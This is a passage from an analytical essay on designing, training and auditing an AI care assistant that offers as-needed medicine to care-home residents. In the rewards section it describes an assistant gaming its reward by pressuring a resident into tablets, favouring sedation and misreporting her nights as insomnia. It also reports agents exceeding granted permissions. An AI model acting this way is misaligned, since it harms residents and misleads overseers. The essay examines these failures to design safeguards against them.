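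The scores change over time. The overseer tells the robot when a dose is due, the most harm that missing it could do and how many hours that harm would take to occur, and the most good that taking it could do and how many hours it would take for that good to be lost. Suppose that a dose is due at 10:00 and that missing it could do considerable harm, scored as 2, after eight hours. If the score rises evenly and the robot treats 1 as the point at which the patient could be harmed, it would notify the overseer at 14:00. It would remind her earlier, once reminding her scored better than leaving her alone. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) later ran the method in a simulated and a real eldercare robot.

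### Objections to the robot's rule

Hooker and Kim object that the rule has the same weaknesses as the intuitions it is based on. People's moral intuitions shift with irrelevant details of a situation, and the evidence they cite suggests that professional ethicists do little better. The Andersons answer that machines should not decide alone where ethicists disagree. Hooker and Kim reply that a machine sometimes has to choose, since doing nothing is also a choice. For a refused painkiller, the Andersons' position is stronger, because the assistant can nearly always fetch a person.

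The objection to scoring autonomy is more serious because, as Hooker and Kim point out, a fixed penalty for violating one person's autonomy can be outweighed by benefits to enough other people. Suppose the woman's pacing wakes ten neighbours in her care home, and letting each of them sleep scores +1. The total of 10 would outweigh a penalty of 2 for pressing a sedative on her after she refused it. Her refusal should therefore be a hard limit, like a missing permission.

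Hooker and Kim also deny that notifying the overseer violates the woman's autonomy. In their theory, an action violates her autonomy only if it interferes with something she plans to do, and her wish that the overseer not know is merely a preference. If she would lose some privilege because of a report, they would require her informed consent to such reports in advance. Their definition seems too narrow, because a woman who doesn't want her daughter to hear about her nights has a real interest in privacy even if nobody stops her from doing anything. But advance consent is a good solution on either view.

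Lucas and Comstock (2015), in *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, argue that a form of utilitarianism, which judges actions by the happiness they produce, gives the same verdict in the Andersons' care case. If so, that verdict can't show that the theory of several duties is right.

The practical limits matter more to a care assistant. The program learned from 18 cases of one type of dilemma, and a doctor supplied the values for harm and benefit. With a when-required medicine, nobody knows in advance whether the dose will help, and a refusal is evidence that it won't. An assistant that kept the benefit of paracetamol at +1 after the woman refused it would be ignoring her answer.

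### Opinions about overriding a refusal

Forcing a patient to take medicine is a much harsher response to refusal than notifying a doctor. *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, by Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, reports four experiments with 2,150 participants on how the public judges it. In a story set in 2035, a doctor orders a nurse to make sure an unwilling patient takes a medicine that would help but is not absolutely necessary. The nurse, either a human or a robot, then forces the patient to take it or respects the refusal. Participants rated the nurse's conduct from 1 to 7.

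In the first experiment, 135 visitors to a Finnish library rated a robot nurse that used force almost a full point lower than a human nurse who did the same. They rated the two about equally when the nurse respected the patient's refusal. Participants in the later experiments also rated the forceful robot lower than the forceful human, whether the story described the nurse as competent or incompetent, whether the patient lived or died, and whether the supervising doctor was a human or an AI.

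Laakasuo and colleagues also read the forced-medication story to 30 residents of Finnish care homes, aged 69 to 97. Many were so troubled by the patient's loss of control that they forgot a robot was involved. Some thought force by a human would be worse, because a human would know what they were doing. Many others said a human nurse could at least explain the order or go back and question the doctor. An assistant that can explain an offer and put the woman through to a carer would address part of that complaint.

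In an experiment published in 2023, a Portuguese team removed the physical force from the story. A human or robot carer explains to a patient why she should take a medicine she finds unpleasant, then either accepts her refusal or tells her she will have to take it. The 524 participants, mostly from Brazil and Portugal, each read one version and gave ratings from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Accepted her refusal | Overrode her refusal |
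|---|---|---|
| Moral acceptability | 5.16 | 4.54 |
| Warmth | 4.88 | 3.39 |
| Competence | 4.83 | 5.14 |
| Trustworthiness | 5.11 | 5.37 |

Participants found it no less acceptable for a robot than for a human to override the refusal, so the harsher judgment of robots in the Finnish experiments may depend on the use of force. The carer who overrode her seemed colder but slightly more trustworthy, though the gain in trust appeared only when the carer had stressed the benefits of taking the medicine rather than the harm of missing it. A company that tuned its assistant to score well on trust could end up with one that explains the benefits of a tablet and then overrides the person's refusal.

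Opinion surveys can show a care home that people would be appalled by a robot that forced medicine on someone, and can help with choices that the rules leave open, such as how many reminders are reasonable. Robohub's *Survey* (2016) launched one such study, about a robot whose elderly user, Annie, refuses her medicine. The researchers argued that patients, families and health workers should help choose a robot's rules, and that if their opinions varied widely, each user might need to adjust her own robot. According to Laakasuo and colleagues, the same two researchers later found that people generally objected to care robots violating autonomy, but that their judgements varied with the type of violation and the patient's illness.

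A survey can't establish that it is right to override a particular woman's refusal, and a majority can't give away her legal right to refuse. Ratings of a fictional carer also don't predict how a resident would feel about a device that speaks to her every night. Participants in the Portuguese experiment were 39 years old on average, and few had needed care themselves.

### When she does not answer

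Silence is harder to interpret than refusal. The woman may have gone back to sleep, not heard the question, or chosen to ignore a machine she finds irritating. She may also be unable to speak. The assistant can't tell which is true from the silence alone, so it has to look at what else is happening.

| What the assistant observes | What it should do |
|---|---|
| She is back in bed and breathing normally | Leave her alone |
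| She is walking about and ignores the question | Ask once more, from where she can see it, and tell the carer if she limps or seems distressed |
| She answers, but her words make no sense | Call a carer |
| She is on the floor, or sitting up and not responding | Call for help at once and keep talking to her |

None of these responses includes giving medicine, because a wrong dose stays in the body for hours, while an unnecessary call only sends somebody down the corridor. Suppose that reaching an injured woman sooner is worth 50 times the trouble of a wasted visit. A 2% chance that she is hurt is then enough to justify calling. Silence also makes a dose riskier, because someone who can't answer may already be sedated or unable to swallow safely.

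Fall detectors already work on this principle. An Apple Watch that senses a hard fall sounds an alarm and taps the wearer's wrist. She can cancel the alarm, but if she lies still for about a minute instead, the watch calls the emergency services. Many alarm pendants open a line to a call centre, where an operator speaks to the wearer and sends someone if she doesn't reply. A detector that looks for a sudden impact can miss a woman who slides slowly off her bed, so an assistant that sees her on the floor should not wait for the pendant to go off.

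The Andersons' later robot, described in Anderson, Anderson and Berenz's *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, can follow a similar sequence. Its inputs include persistent immobility and an ignored warning, and its possible actions include warning the person and notifying an overseer. In their example, a warning scores −1 for autonomy and a notification scores −2, which favors trying the warning first. That order makes sense for someone who has sat in a chair all morning, but after a fall, even a short wait between the warning and the notification needs a fixed limit.

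The assistant must also make sure the call reaches somebody. If a daughter's phone goes to voicemail, the assistant should try the next contact and then the emergency services. In a care home, it should keep calling until a carer confirms they are coming.

### Rescue medicines

Some people need medicine when they can't ask for it. A prescriber can authorise it in advance, in a plan that states which signs to act on, the dose and when to call an ambulance. The plan gives standing permission to act in an emergency, and its details replace the person's request.

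A reliever inhaler, usually salbutamol, opens the airways within minutes during an asthma attack. Someone having a severe attack may be too breathless to finish a sentence, but she can often nod or reach for the inhaler. The assistant should not wait for a spoken yes before it tells her where the inhaler is, turns on the light, reads out the steps in her plan and calls for help. Breathlessness can also come from heart failure or a chest infection, which an inhaler may not relieve, so the plan has to state how many puffs to try before calling an ambulance. A severe attack needs an ambulance straight away. Since 2014, British schools have been allowed to keep a spare inhaler for pupils with asthma whose parents have agreed in writing, which likewise settles permission before an attack.

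A person having a convulsive seizure can't take part in the decision. Her plan may tell a trained carer to put liquid midazolam between her gum and cheek if the seizure lasts five minutes, because long seizures can be fatal. Midazolam is a benzodiazepine, like several of the sleeping tablets that the assistant should not suggest, but the balance of benefit and harm is very different in a seizure. If stopping the seizure is worth 100 on the scale used for the woman's two medicines, and the drug's harms and possible errors add up to 12, the threshold is 0.12, compared with 0.7 for the sleeping tablet. Those values are invented. A seizure is also a far clearer sign than pacing, and the carer can time it.

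A carer should still give the midazolam. It can slow breathing, so someone has to stay and watch the patient, and the plan may forbid a second dose. The assistant can record when the seizure began, since frightened people often misjudge this, and tell the ambulance crew when the carer gave the drug. Some machines do treat emergencies without asking. An implanted defibrillator, for example, shocks the heart when its rhythm meets criteria set by a doctor. But a defibrillator, like an insulin pump, measures what it treats, whereas a bedroom camera could mistake fainting or violent shivering for a seizure.

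### When she refuses a call for help

The robot ElliQ follows a stricter rule about calls than a fall detector does. Its ethics code allows it to share data only with the user's "explicit and specific permission". Dor Skuler, chief executive of Intuition Robotics, gives an example in AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health*. After a user repeatedly told ElliQ that she wasn't feeling well, it asked whether it could tell her contact person. She went to an emergency department, where staff treated her for a urinary infection that had led to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The example shows how asking can work, but a single story from the company that sells the robot can't establish how often such questions help.

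Skuler told AARP that ElliQ "doesn't do anything without a user's permission". If the woman had said no, that rule would have kept ElliQ from telling anyone. ElliQ could still have explained its concern, asked again later or urged her to phone a doctor herself. If she had still refused, she might have stayed at home with sepsis. Sepsis can cause confusion, so her refusal might have been a symptom.

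The version of the code that Berlinger and colleagues print has no exception for emergencies. They also write that ElliQ can notify a caregiver on its own if a user is unwell, which fits the permission rule only if the user agreed to it beforehand. Under a blanket exception for danger, a user who expects the device to report her may stop telling it when she feels ill, so it could not alert a caregiver to the illness.

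It would be better to ask her on an ordinary afternoon: "If you seem very ill and tell me not to ring your daughter, may I ring her anyway?" The assistant can record her permission or refusal and look it up later, much like the advance consent that Hooker and Kim recommend. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a suitable format for such rules in a care robot, with a default followed by exceptions. One of its rules allows the robot to share data unless consent is missing or the person asking is unauthorised. For the woman's nights, the assistant should by default tell no one outside her care team without her permission. The exceptions would be the circumstances she has agreed to, and any emergency in which she doesn't respond or seems too confused to decide.

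This still leaves the woman who is clear-headed but seriously ill, and who has refused a call both in advance and tonight. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (2025), a literature review, lists as an open question whether robots may ever act without consent to protect someone. If she understands the danger, the assistant should respect her answer, tell her plainly which worrying signs it has detected, offer to connect her to a nurse she can question herself, and keep checking on her. If she stops answering or no longer makes sense, her earlier refusal of a call to her daughter should not stop it from calling an ambulance, unless she has made a valid advance decision that covers this situation.

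## Training the assistant to keep to its thresholds

An assistant might fail to follow a care home's thresholds and rules about refusals even if the home has settled all of them. Companies train language models mainly to answer requests, so a model that starts conversations also has to learn when to say nothing.

### What models do without this training

*HALO* provides the most detailed evidence on how current models behave. It tested ten models on 400 constructed scenarios from areas of life such as travel, family and health. At each test point, a model received the events so far, could search the person's records, and then took one action or none. Twenty annotators sorted 8,000 of these responses into four levels (observing, drawing attention to something, preparing something, or carrying it out) and judged whether each was acceptable.

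The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, responded acceptably 72.88% of the time, and the worst, GPT-OSS-20B, did so 30.38% of the time. Of the 3,575 responses that annotators rejected, 61.20% came too early, went too far, or both.

| Share of responses | All areas of life | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Observed only | 10.5% | 10.0% |
| Drew attention | 69.2% | 77.4% |
| Prepared something | 4.2% | 7.0% |
| Carried something out | 16.1% | 5.6% |
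| Wrongly did nothing | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| Too early | 22.0% | 21.4% |
| Too late | 7.5% | 9.8% |
| Too little help | 7.2% | 9.1% |
| Too much help | 14.7% | 11.9% |
| Acceptable | 55.3% | 53.3% |

The models were more cautious about health. They carried out the fewest actions and overstepped least often in this area, but late and insufficient help was also most common there. Even so, they were more than twice as likely to be early as late.

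In these scenarios, a model could at most send a message, change a calendar, or make or refund a payment, none of which is equivalent to giving someone a drug. Only one annotator judged each response. Each test point was also judged in isolation, so the scores don't reflect how irritating a sixth interruption in one night would be.

Making a model less active would not always improve it. At the 623 test points used for both models, Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened 29 percentage points more often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Relative to Flash, its extra useful actions raised its acceptability by 6 points, but acting when it should have held back lowered it by 21. Between two Qwen models, however, the more active one scored 14 points higher.

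*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) also found many failures to act. Its test, Proactivity-Gym, has an agent work for a simulated user for seven to ten simulated days. Some users want to approve every change, some allow preparation, and some delegate named actions completely. When a user had delegated an action, the agents made no valid attempt at it in 77% of cases.

The two tests use different tasks, so they don't contradict each other. In both, models often misjudged how far they could go. Proactivity-Gym measures this directly, as the share of tasks in which the agent went exactly as far as the user wanted. Claude Opus 5 had the best result, at 54%. More reasoning may not help much. Raising GPT 5.6 Sol's reasoning effort improved its task score from 50 to 59 out of 100, but increased that share only from 51% to 54%.

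AI judges also rated how much a user would trust each agent, and they gave the same Claude system 4.35 out of 5. Thirty students and professionals were less forgiving. They read week-long logs, including one in which an agent that was supposed to ask first added a study session to a calendar without asking, though the session was correct. On average, their trust fell by 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an agent stopped respecting the user's wishes, and rose by only 1.27 when it started respecting them again. They were reading about somebody else's calendar, so the numbers don't transfer to care-home residents. But a resident who loses trust in the assistant may start refusing paracetamol she needs.

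### Collecting nights when silence was right

Training starts with a collection of decision points, and many of them should be moments when the assistant ought to stay silent. A model trained on too few of these can act too often. In *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on records of computer use in which 88% of the labels were for acting. The model chose to act on roughly four in five test events, although only about 24% of them definitely required help.

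*ProACT* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that join group discussions, using 1,622 cases that call for speaking and 1,622 that call for silence. In some of the silent cases, people are already solving the problem themselves. The equivalent in a care home is a night when the carer is already coming down the corridor.

For the woman in the hallway, each decision point should contain only what the assistant could have known at that moment from her movements, the administration record and her care plan. What the carer found afterwards should go in a separate field, because someone who knows her hip hurt will more easily see a limp in the video.

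Need and permission should also have separate labels. Suppose a woman is limping because her hip hurts, but she has already had three doses of paracetamol in 24 hours, the most her care plan allows. If the only label is "should not have offered", the model will learn that her limp is not a sign of pain. With two labels, it can learn that she was in pain but could not have another dose, so it should have told the carer.

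Acceptance is harder to learn because the assistant sees an answer only when it makes an offer. *PRISM* corrects for this with inverse propensity scoring, which gives more weight to answers from situations where offers are rare. If the assistant makes an offer on one in four similar nights, each answer counts four times. The method can't correct for situations where the assistant never makes an offer.

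### Turning scores into probabilities

The thresholds only work if the assistant's probabilities are about right. To train a small language model to estimate them, the *PRISM* team first had a larger one, DeepSeek-R1, go through records of people coding, writing and doing everyday tasks. For each moment, it estimated how likely the person was to need help and to accept it. The team then scored the estimates against labels of 1 for yes and 0 for no:

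score = acceptance label − (estimated need − need label)² − (estimated acceptance − acceptance label)²

The last term applies only when the larger model predicted a need. If it gave 0.9 for need and 0.8 for acceptance and both labels were 1, the example scored 1 − 0.01 − 0.04 = 0.95. The team used this score to select 1,800 examples, less than a third of the original data, and trained the small model on them in about two and a half hours on one graphics processor.

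On the test recordings, 23% of the small model's suggestions were false alarms, compared with 28% for DeepSeek-R1 and 50% for an earlier model trained for the same task. It still caught 99% of the moments that called for help. Human evaluators judged 26% of its suggestions to be false alarms, compared with 30% of DeepSeek-R1's.

A care home that uses the scoring formula should rank nights when the assistant stayed silent separately from nights when it offered help. A well-judged silence scores at most 0 if the person would have refused help, while a well-judged offer scores nearly 1, so a single ranking would tend to discard the silent nights.

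The team also compared three rules for speaking, using the small model before any of this training.

| Rule for speaking | Moments caught | Suggestions that were false alarms | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 50% | 92.4% | 28.2% | 80.7% |
| Threshold set from costs | 38.5% | 40.3% | 46.8% |
| Threshold set from costs and estimated need | 72.4% | 31.7% | 70.3% |

The fixed threshold performed better. The team attributes this to poor calibration, since a threshold calculated from a wrong estimate of need will also be wrong. That is plausible but may not be the whole explanation. If a missed need was penalized twice as heavily as a false alarm, as in several of the team's other tests, the second rule's threshold should have been 33%. That is below 50%, so the model should have caught more moments rather than fewer. The inverted formula in the paper's appendix would give 67%,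 which fits the result better. But in another test, a higher penalty for false alarms made the model more cautious, as the correct formula predicts, so it is unclear from the paper which version the comparison used.

The evidence from the trained model is cleaner. Calibrating the model cut false alarms from 25.2% to 22.9% of suggestions. In a separate check, calibration reduced the average gap between the predicted probability of need and its observed frequency from 21.5 percentage points to 12.2. An error of 12.2 points is still large for a care assistant, because in the earlier example an offer of paracetamol became worthwhile at a probability of 17%.

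Both teams used temperature scaling, which divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant. Liu and colleagues used a constant of about 3.27, which turns a stated 90% into 66% and a stated 10% into 34%. A stated 50% stays the same, so an assistant that acts above 50% behaves as it did before. But an assistant that offers paracetamol above 17% would now offer it on nights when it was previously silent.

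A constant above 1, like this one, pulls every estimate towards 50%. The *PRISM* team's constants were below 1 (0.5 for need and 0.7 for acceptance), so they pushed every estimate away from 50%. Neither kind is enough for a model that learned from equal numbers of painful and painless wakings. If pain is rarer in the home, all of its estimates need to come down:

corrected odds = stated odds × (odds of pain in the home / odds of pain in the training data)

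If the model's estimated probability of pain is 73%, the odds are about 2.67. If pain causes 20% of wakings in the home, the odds there are 0.25, compared with 1 in the training data. Multiplying 2.67 by 0.25 gives corrected odds of 0.67, or a probability of 40%. The correction assumes that pain produces the same signs in the home as in the training data, so the home still has to compare the result with what its own carers find.

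### Keeping the gate outside the language model

The language model can estimate probabilities and word the offer, but a short separate program should decide whether the assistant speaks. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) describes this arrangement for agents that operate computers, in which a model supplies probabilities and fixed rules compare them with thresholds. The agent also rechecks its target just before it acts. A care assistant needs the same check, because a carer may have arrived or recorded a dose since the assistant decided to speak.

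With a separate gate, a home can look up its thresholds and change them without retraining anything, whereas nobody can look up a threshold that exists only in the model's training. *PRISM* first treated a missed need as four times as bad as a false alarm, then as slightly less bad. False alarms fell from 29.6% of suggestions to 23.2%, and the share of needs caught fell from 100% to 89.6%. If a panel of residents and nurses decides that night-time offers are more disturbing than it had thought, someone can change one number that afternoon and sign for the change.

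A separate gate can also enforce permissions that a model has read but not followed. In one *HALO* scenario, the agent was allowed to send a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Claude Opus 5.5 and Qwen 3.8-27B both retrieved that restriction. Qwen sent the two words, while Claude added a name, a place and a request for Saturday morning. A program that compared the message with the permission would have blocked Claude's message.

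The assistant can use a small model instead of a language model to estimate when help is needed. Liu and colleagues' model links events that involve the same file, program or web page, scores each moment, and passes it to a language model only if the score is high enough. It ranked a moment that required help above one that didn't 74% of the time, compared with 67% for the best language model they tested. It ran in 14 milliseconds on a laptop, so a similar model could run in a resident's home and process her movements without sending the data elsewhere.

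Choosing the moment produced a modest gain. Language models guided by the whole system scored 12.7 points higher on F1 than models that decided without it. When the researchers removed only the choice of moment and had the language model respond to every event, the score fell by 3.2 points. Most of the advantage therefore came from other parts of the system, such as identifying relevant files for the language model. The study used activity on computers and phones, so nobody yet knows whether the small model's advantage would hold for signs such as limps and bathroom visits.

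### Rewards that teach the wrong lesson

Developers often train an agent by rewarding good results, and an obvious way to train an assistant that makes offers is to reward it when an offer is accepted. Suppose a home let the assistant offer the sleeping tablet when there was a 60% chance that the woman needed it. As in the earlier example, she accepts a neutral offer on 75% of the nights she needs the tablet and on 12.5% of the others, so she accepts on half of all nights. Now suppose the assistant learns to say "I think you should take something", which raises those figures to 95% and 80%. She then accepts on 89% of nights, and the assistant's reward rises from 0.5 to 0.89 per offer. The value of the offer to her falls from +0.5 to −1.03, because she now takes many tablets she doesn't need.

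Rewarding the estimated benefit instead would correct this for the sleeping tablet but not for paracetamol. If pressure raised her acceptance of paracetamol to 90% on painful nights and 60% on others, the calculated value of an offer when the chance of pain is 40% would rise from 0.73 to 0.94, because more of her pain would be treated. The calculation gives no weight to her freedom to refuse, so the home has to fix the permitted wording in advance and not let the assistant experiment with it.

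Rewarding the assistant for quiet nights could also teach it to favor sedation over asking about pain. If it earned a point for every minute without movement, a sleeping tablet would bring in about 25 points. Asking about her hip and fetching a warm pack might keep her up for 20 minutes and lose it 20 points. Even without permission to offer the tablet, the assistant could learn to pass on her requests for it quickly, avoid asking about pain, and describe her bad nights to the prescriber as insomnia. The home should instead check whether she walks comfortably at breakfast, whether she is alert at noon, and what she says about the night.

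An assistant can also learn to say nothing. The table uses the earlier example of 100 wakings, 20 of them painful, and a detector that raises 40 flags. The last column gives the total value of the paracetamol offers on the scale used for the thresholds.

| Policy | Offers without pain | Painful wakings with no offer | Correct decisions | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never offer | 0 | 20 | 80 | 0 |
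| Offer after a flag | 24 | 4 | 72 | 29 |
| Always offer | 80 | 0 | 20 | 9 |

An assistant penalised only for unneeded offers would learn never to offer help. Rewarding correct decisions would also teach it to stay silent, because silence is right on 80 wakings and following the flags is right on only 72. Penalising only missed needs would make it offer too often. In *HALO*, Qwen 3.8-27B never wrongly did nothing, but it chose to hold back in only 0.38% of its responses, and barely more than half of its responses were acceptable. Tang and colleagues argue that neither an acceptance rate nor accuracy at spotting the right moment can establish an agent's value, and that developers should compare its help with staying silent.

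It is safer to reward the model for accurate forecasts than for what happens after an offer. Suppose the penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. If the chance of pain is 40%, the model minimizes its average penalty by stating 40%, which gives 0.24, compared with 0.49 if it states 90%. Persuading her to accept an offer does not reduce the penalty. This protection requires that the forecasting model have no control over the offers. Otherwise, it could make her nights easier to predict by keeping her sedated.

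### Who supplies the labels

*PRISM* took its labels from three AI models, which agreed with the majority of seven volunteers on 89% of 229 events. The volunteers included students of programming and business. This agreement suggests that AI models can judge when to help with computer tasks, but it doesn't show that they can recognise pain in a woman with dementia. Proactivity-Gym's generous trust scores are another reason not to let AI judges decide whether an agent overstepped.

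*HALO* included a small attempt to train a model to replace its annotators. A Qwen model trained on 7,600 of their labelled responses correctly predicted whether a response was acceptable 56% of the time. Approving every response would have been about as accurate, since 55% of all the responses were acceptable. After training, the model was also worse at giving the right verdict and the right reasons together.

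For care, different people can answer different questions:

| Question | Who should answer |
|---|---|
| Did her hip hurt? | The resident if she can, otherwise a nurse or carer who examined her |
| Could she safely have another dose? | A pharmacist, using the prescription and a checked administration record |
| Did she mind the interruption? | The resident, that night or the next morning |
| Should the assistant have waited, asked, offered or called? | Nurses who see only what the assistant could have known |

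Reviewers will sometimes disagree, even about simple cases. When two reviewers first checked each *HALO* scenario, both approved only 214 of the 400. For their *ProACT* test, Yang and colleagues sent human reviewers 694 cases where the AI labellers had disagreed or the evidence was unclear. A care home should keep such cases, because an assistant trained only on obvious cases would be least prepared for doubtful ones.

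How to settle a disagreement depends on what it is about. If two nurses disagree about whether a recording shows pain, the woman's own answer or an examination is better evidence than a third nurse's vote. If neither is available, the label should stay uncertain. If three of five nurses say "pain", the probability of pain isn't necessarily 60%, because all five may be relying on the same misleading sign. If a pharmacist and a nurse disagree about whether the plan allows a dose, the assistant should not offer it until the prescriber has clarified the plan.

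A resident may also say that she was in pain but would rather have been left alone. A nurse who thinks the offer was right can still hold that there was a need. The home should record the need and, if the resident has capacity to make that choice, count disturbing her as a greater harm from then on. If it relabelled the night as painless, the model would become worse at recognising pain in other residents.

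Labelling takes a lot of staff time. A home with 40 residents who get up one and a half times a night on average would produce 1,800 wakings in 30 days, as many examples as *PRISM* used. Labelling them at three minutes each would take one person 90 hours. Most of the wakings would probably come from a few restless residents. Several homes would have to share the work, and residents would have to consent to the use of their records.

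### Written principles and numeric limits

Some designers would rather give a language model written principles, such as "offer comfort when someone seems to be in pain, and never press her". Principles can cover signs such as slurred speech, which a formula based only on her hip, her last dose and the time would miss.

Nobody can tell from a principle how sure the model must be before it wakes the person in its care, and the model's interpretation of the principle may change with the wording of a message or after an update. A numeric threshold gives the same answer for the same inputs, and an inspector can read it. The Andersons' learned rule for robots lies between the two, because a program derived it from examples but a person can still read its conditions.

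The two approaches work well together if the principles can only make the assistant more cautious with medicines. The gate decides whether an offer is permitted, and the language model can then cancel the offer and call a carer if something looks wrong. The model should not be able to approve an offer that the gate has refused, however good its argument sounds. This arrangement will sometimes block a useful offer or call a carer unnecessarily. The home should count the cancellations, because an overcautious model could cancel so many offers that it in effect restores the policy of never offering.

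### Learning one person's habits

The assistant should also learn how often this woman wakes in pain. It can start from the home's average of 20%, weighted as if it came from ten wakings, two of them painful. If carers then check on her during 20 wakings and find pain in ten, the new estimate is (2 + 10) / (10 + 20), or 40%. A flag that used to mean a 40% chance of pain now means a 64% chance, so the assistant will reach its thresholds more often even though they haven't changed.

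Carers must also check some wakings that the assistant did not flag. In the earlier example, pain caused 20% of all wakings but 40% of the flagged ones. If carers checked on the resident only after a flag, the assistant would conclude that her usual rate was 40%, which already reflects the flag, and then count the flag as evidence again. Accepted offers are an even worse measure, because a resident who agrees to everything would appear to be in pain every night.

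Habits also go out of date. *Report on The 1st Workshop on Human-Centered Proactive and Personalized Agents* (2026) describes participants' concerns about what an agent should remember, what it may infer, and when it should forget. If the woman has her hip replaced, the assistant should discard its old estimate of her pain, and staff should review the permission to offer paracetamol for it.

None of this learning changes the permission ledger. Proactivity-Gym similarly keeps permission separate for its simulated users. Fixed rules record what each user has approved, and a language model then writes the reply. Even if the reply sounds more generous than the recorded decision, the agent gains no extra permission. Likewise, a care assistant should not treat a friendly "you know what I like" as extra permission.

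## Auditing the assistant before and during use

A company can train its assistant well and still not know how it will behave in a particular care home, because sensors, gaps in the records and residents' illnesses differ from home to home. The home has to find out before anyone depends on the assistant, and keep checking afterwards because residents, staff and software change. The safest way to do both is to release the assistant in stages, with the conditions for moving forward or back agreed beforehand.

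### Four stages of release

| Stage | What the assistant does | What it must achieve to move on | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted scenarios | Responds to invented nights written by nurses and pharmacists | No breach of a permission, dose limit or refusal, and a call for help in every emergency | Any breach |
| Silent running | Watches real nights and logs what it would have done | Its probabilities match what carers find, and it recognises pain at least as often as carers do | Poor calibration, or more false interventions than the home's panel accepts |
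| Offers with approval | Proposes each offer to a carer, who allows or blocks it | An agreed number of offers without serious harm, and few that carers had good reason to block | A serious harm, or a proposal outside its permissions |
| Limited independence | Makes permitted offers of paracetamol by itself, while a carer still gives the tablets | It keeps meeting the earlier standards | A serious harm, a worsening measure or a software update |

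The scripted nights should include difficult cases, such as one where the woman in the hallway had her third dose of paracetamol at 20:15, or one where her permission row is blank. A company can run thousands of these cases in an afternoon, so it is reasonable to demand no breaches. But a scripted test, like *HALO*, usually can't show how often the assistant would interrupt her over a whole night.

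During silent running, carers should not see the assistant's conclusions, or the home can't compare them fairly with the carers' own. The comparison also provides a human baseline for recognising pain, which error studies such as CHUMS don't measure. The one exception to the silence is that the assistant must call for help if it detects someone on the floor who isn't answering, even if that affects the experiment.

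Silent running can't show how a resident reacts when the assistant speaks to her at three in the morning, so in the next stage the assistant makes real offers, but only after a carer approves them. Carers get used to approving things, and one who allows 200 proposals in a row, each within two seconds, is no longer checking them. The home can test for this by occasionally inserting a proposal the carer ought to block, such as paracetamol for a resident who has already had her maximum dose, while a separate lock stops it from reaching the resident. Carers should know that the home does this.

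How much testing the assistant repeats should depend on what went wrong or changed. A broken sensor in one bedroom affects only one resident, but an update that changes how the assistant recognises pain affects everyone, so the new version should go through the scripted nights and then a period of silent running. The assistant should also go through silent running before it is allowed to offer a second medicine, because success with paracetamol is poor evidence of how it will handle a medicine that sedates.

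### What each decision should leave behind

Nobody can audit a decision from the administration record alone. CQC's requirements cover the reason for a when-required dose, the amount and the effect, but not what the assistant believed when it spoke. It needs a decision record as well. For one night, the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time and software version | 03:00, version 4.2 |
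| Signs seen | Up since 02:51, limping on the right, has been to the toilet |
| Medicines checked | Last paracetamol at 13:05, one dose in the past 24 hours |
| Probability of pain | 40% |
| Threshold for an offer | 17% |
| Permission relied on | Offer paracetamol for right hip pain, valid until the four-week review |
| Alternatives tried | Warm pack, which she declined |
| Her answer | Said "it's my hip" and accepted paracetamol |
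| Action | Called the carer, who gave two tablets at 03:12 |
| Outcome | Walking more easily at 04:00, alert at breakfast, no fall |

The assistant should save its estimate of the probability that the resident has a need before she answers, and nobody should be able to change it later. Otherwise a 40% guess could be changed to a confident diagnosis once she has said that her hip hurts. The record should also include the threshold for acting that applied at the time, because the home may have changed it since. A carer should enter the outcome, because the assistant might record a success when a resident lay down in pain.

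Records this detailed show how a person spends her nights, so the home should restrict access to them and delete them once it no longer needs them for her care or the audit.

### Sampling the silences

When the assistant misses a need, no offer or dose follows, so an auditor who reads only the assistant's interventions will never find these misses. In the earlier example of 100 wakings, an auditor who looked only at the 40 flags would find the 24 false alarms but none of the four painful wakings the assistant missed.

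The assistant should keep a short record each time it detects that a resident is up but stays silent, and carers should check a random sample of those wakings. In a home with 1,800 wakings a month, the assistant would stay silent for about 1,080. Checking one in ten of these would mean 108 checks, or three to four a night, and might find seven residents in pain. Multiplying by ten gives an estimate of 70 missed needs. The true number could plausibly be from about 30 to 140, so the home would need several months of checks to learn whether the assistant was improving.

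Sampling the times when sensors registered a resident as awake and the assistant stayed silent will miss a resident who lies still because moving hurts. The sensors don't register her as awake, so those times never enter the sample. Carers can find her only by looking in at random times or by asking residents in the morning whether they were in pain.

### Four measures to follow

The **false-intervention rate** is the number of false interventions divided by the hours in which the assistant was actually monitoring. Hours when a sensor was unplugged are excluded because they would make the rate look better. At one and a half wakings in an eight-hour night, 100 wakings take about 533 hours. If the assistant made an offer after every flag, the 24 unneeded offers would come to 0.045 an hour, or roughly one every three nights. Because an assistant that never intervenes has a rate of zero, the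 home should always report the share of needs missed beside this figure.

To check calibration, the auditor groups wakings by the assistant's stated probability of pain and compares each group with what carers found. Among 50 wakings rated at about 40%, carers should find pain in about 20. With only 50 wakings, chance alone could put the rate anywhere from 26% to 54%. Measuring it to within five percentage points takes about 370 checked wakings in that group.

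The home should count when-required doses per resident, separately for each medicine, and compare them with the months before it began using the assistant. A rise in paracetamol may be an improvement in a home where staff had been missing pain. A rise in sleeping tablets would need an explanation, because the assistant has no permission to suggest them.

If a resident takes a sleeping tablet at three in the morning, the home should count her falls until at least late morning. It should ideally compare them with her falls after nights when she was up at a similar hour and took nothing, although the nights she took the tablet may have been her worst. The home should also count falls after she refuses an offer of the tablet, because getting up to talk to the assistant could make her fall even without medicine.

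One home can't measure a moderate effect on falls. If a sleeping tablet multiplied her risk by 1.4, the frailer resident in the earlier estimate would have about 41 falls in 10,000 days without a tablet and about 58 with one. An auditor would need roughly 28,000 days with a tablet and 28,000 without for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Homes should investigate each fall individually and pool their counts.

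### How many clean cases are enough

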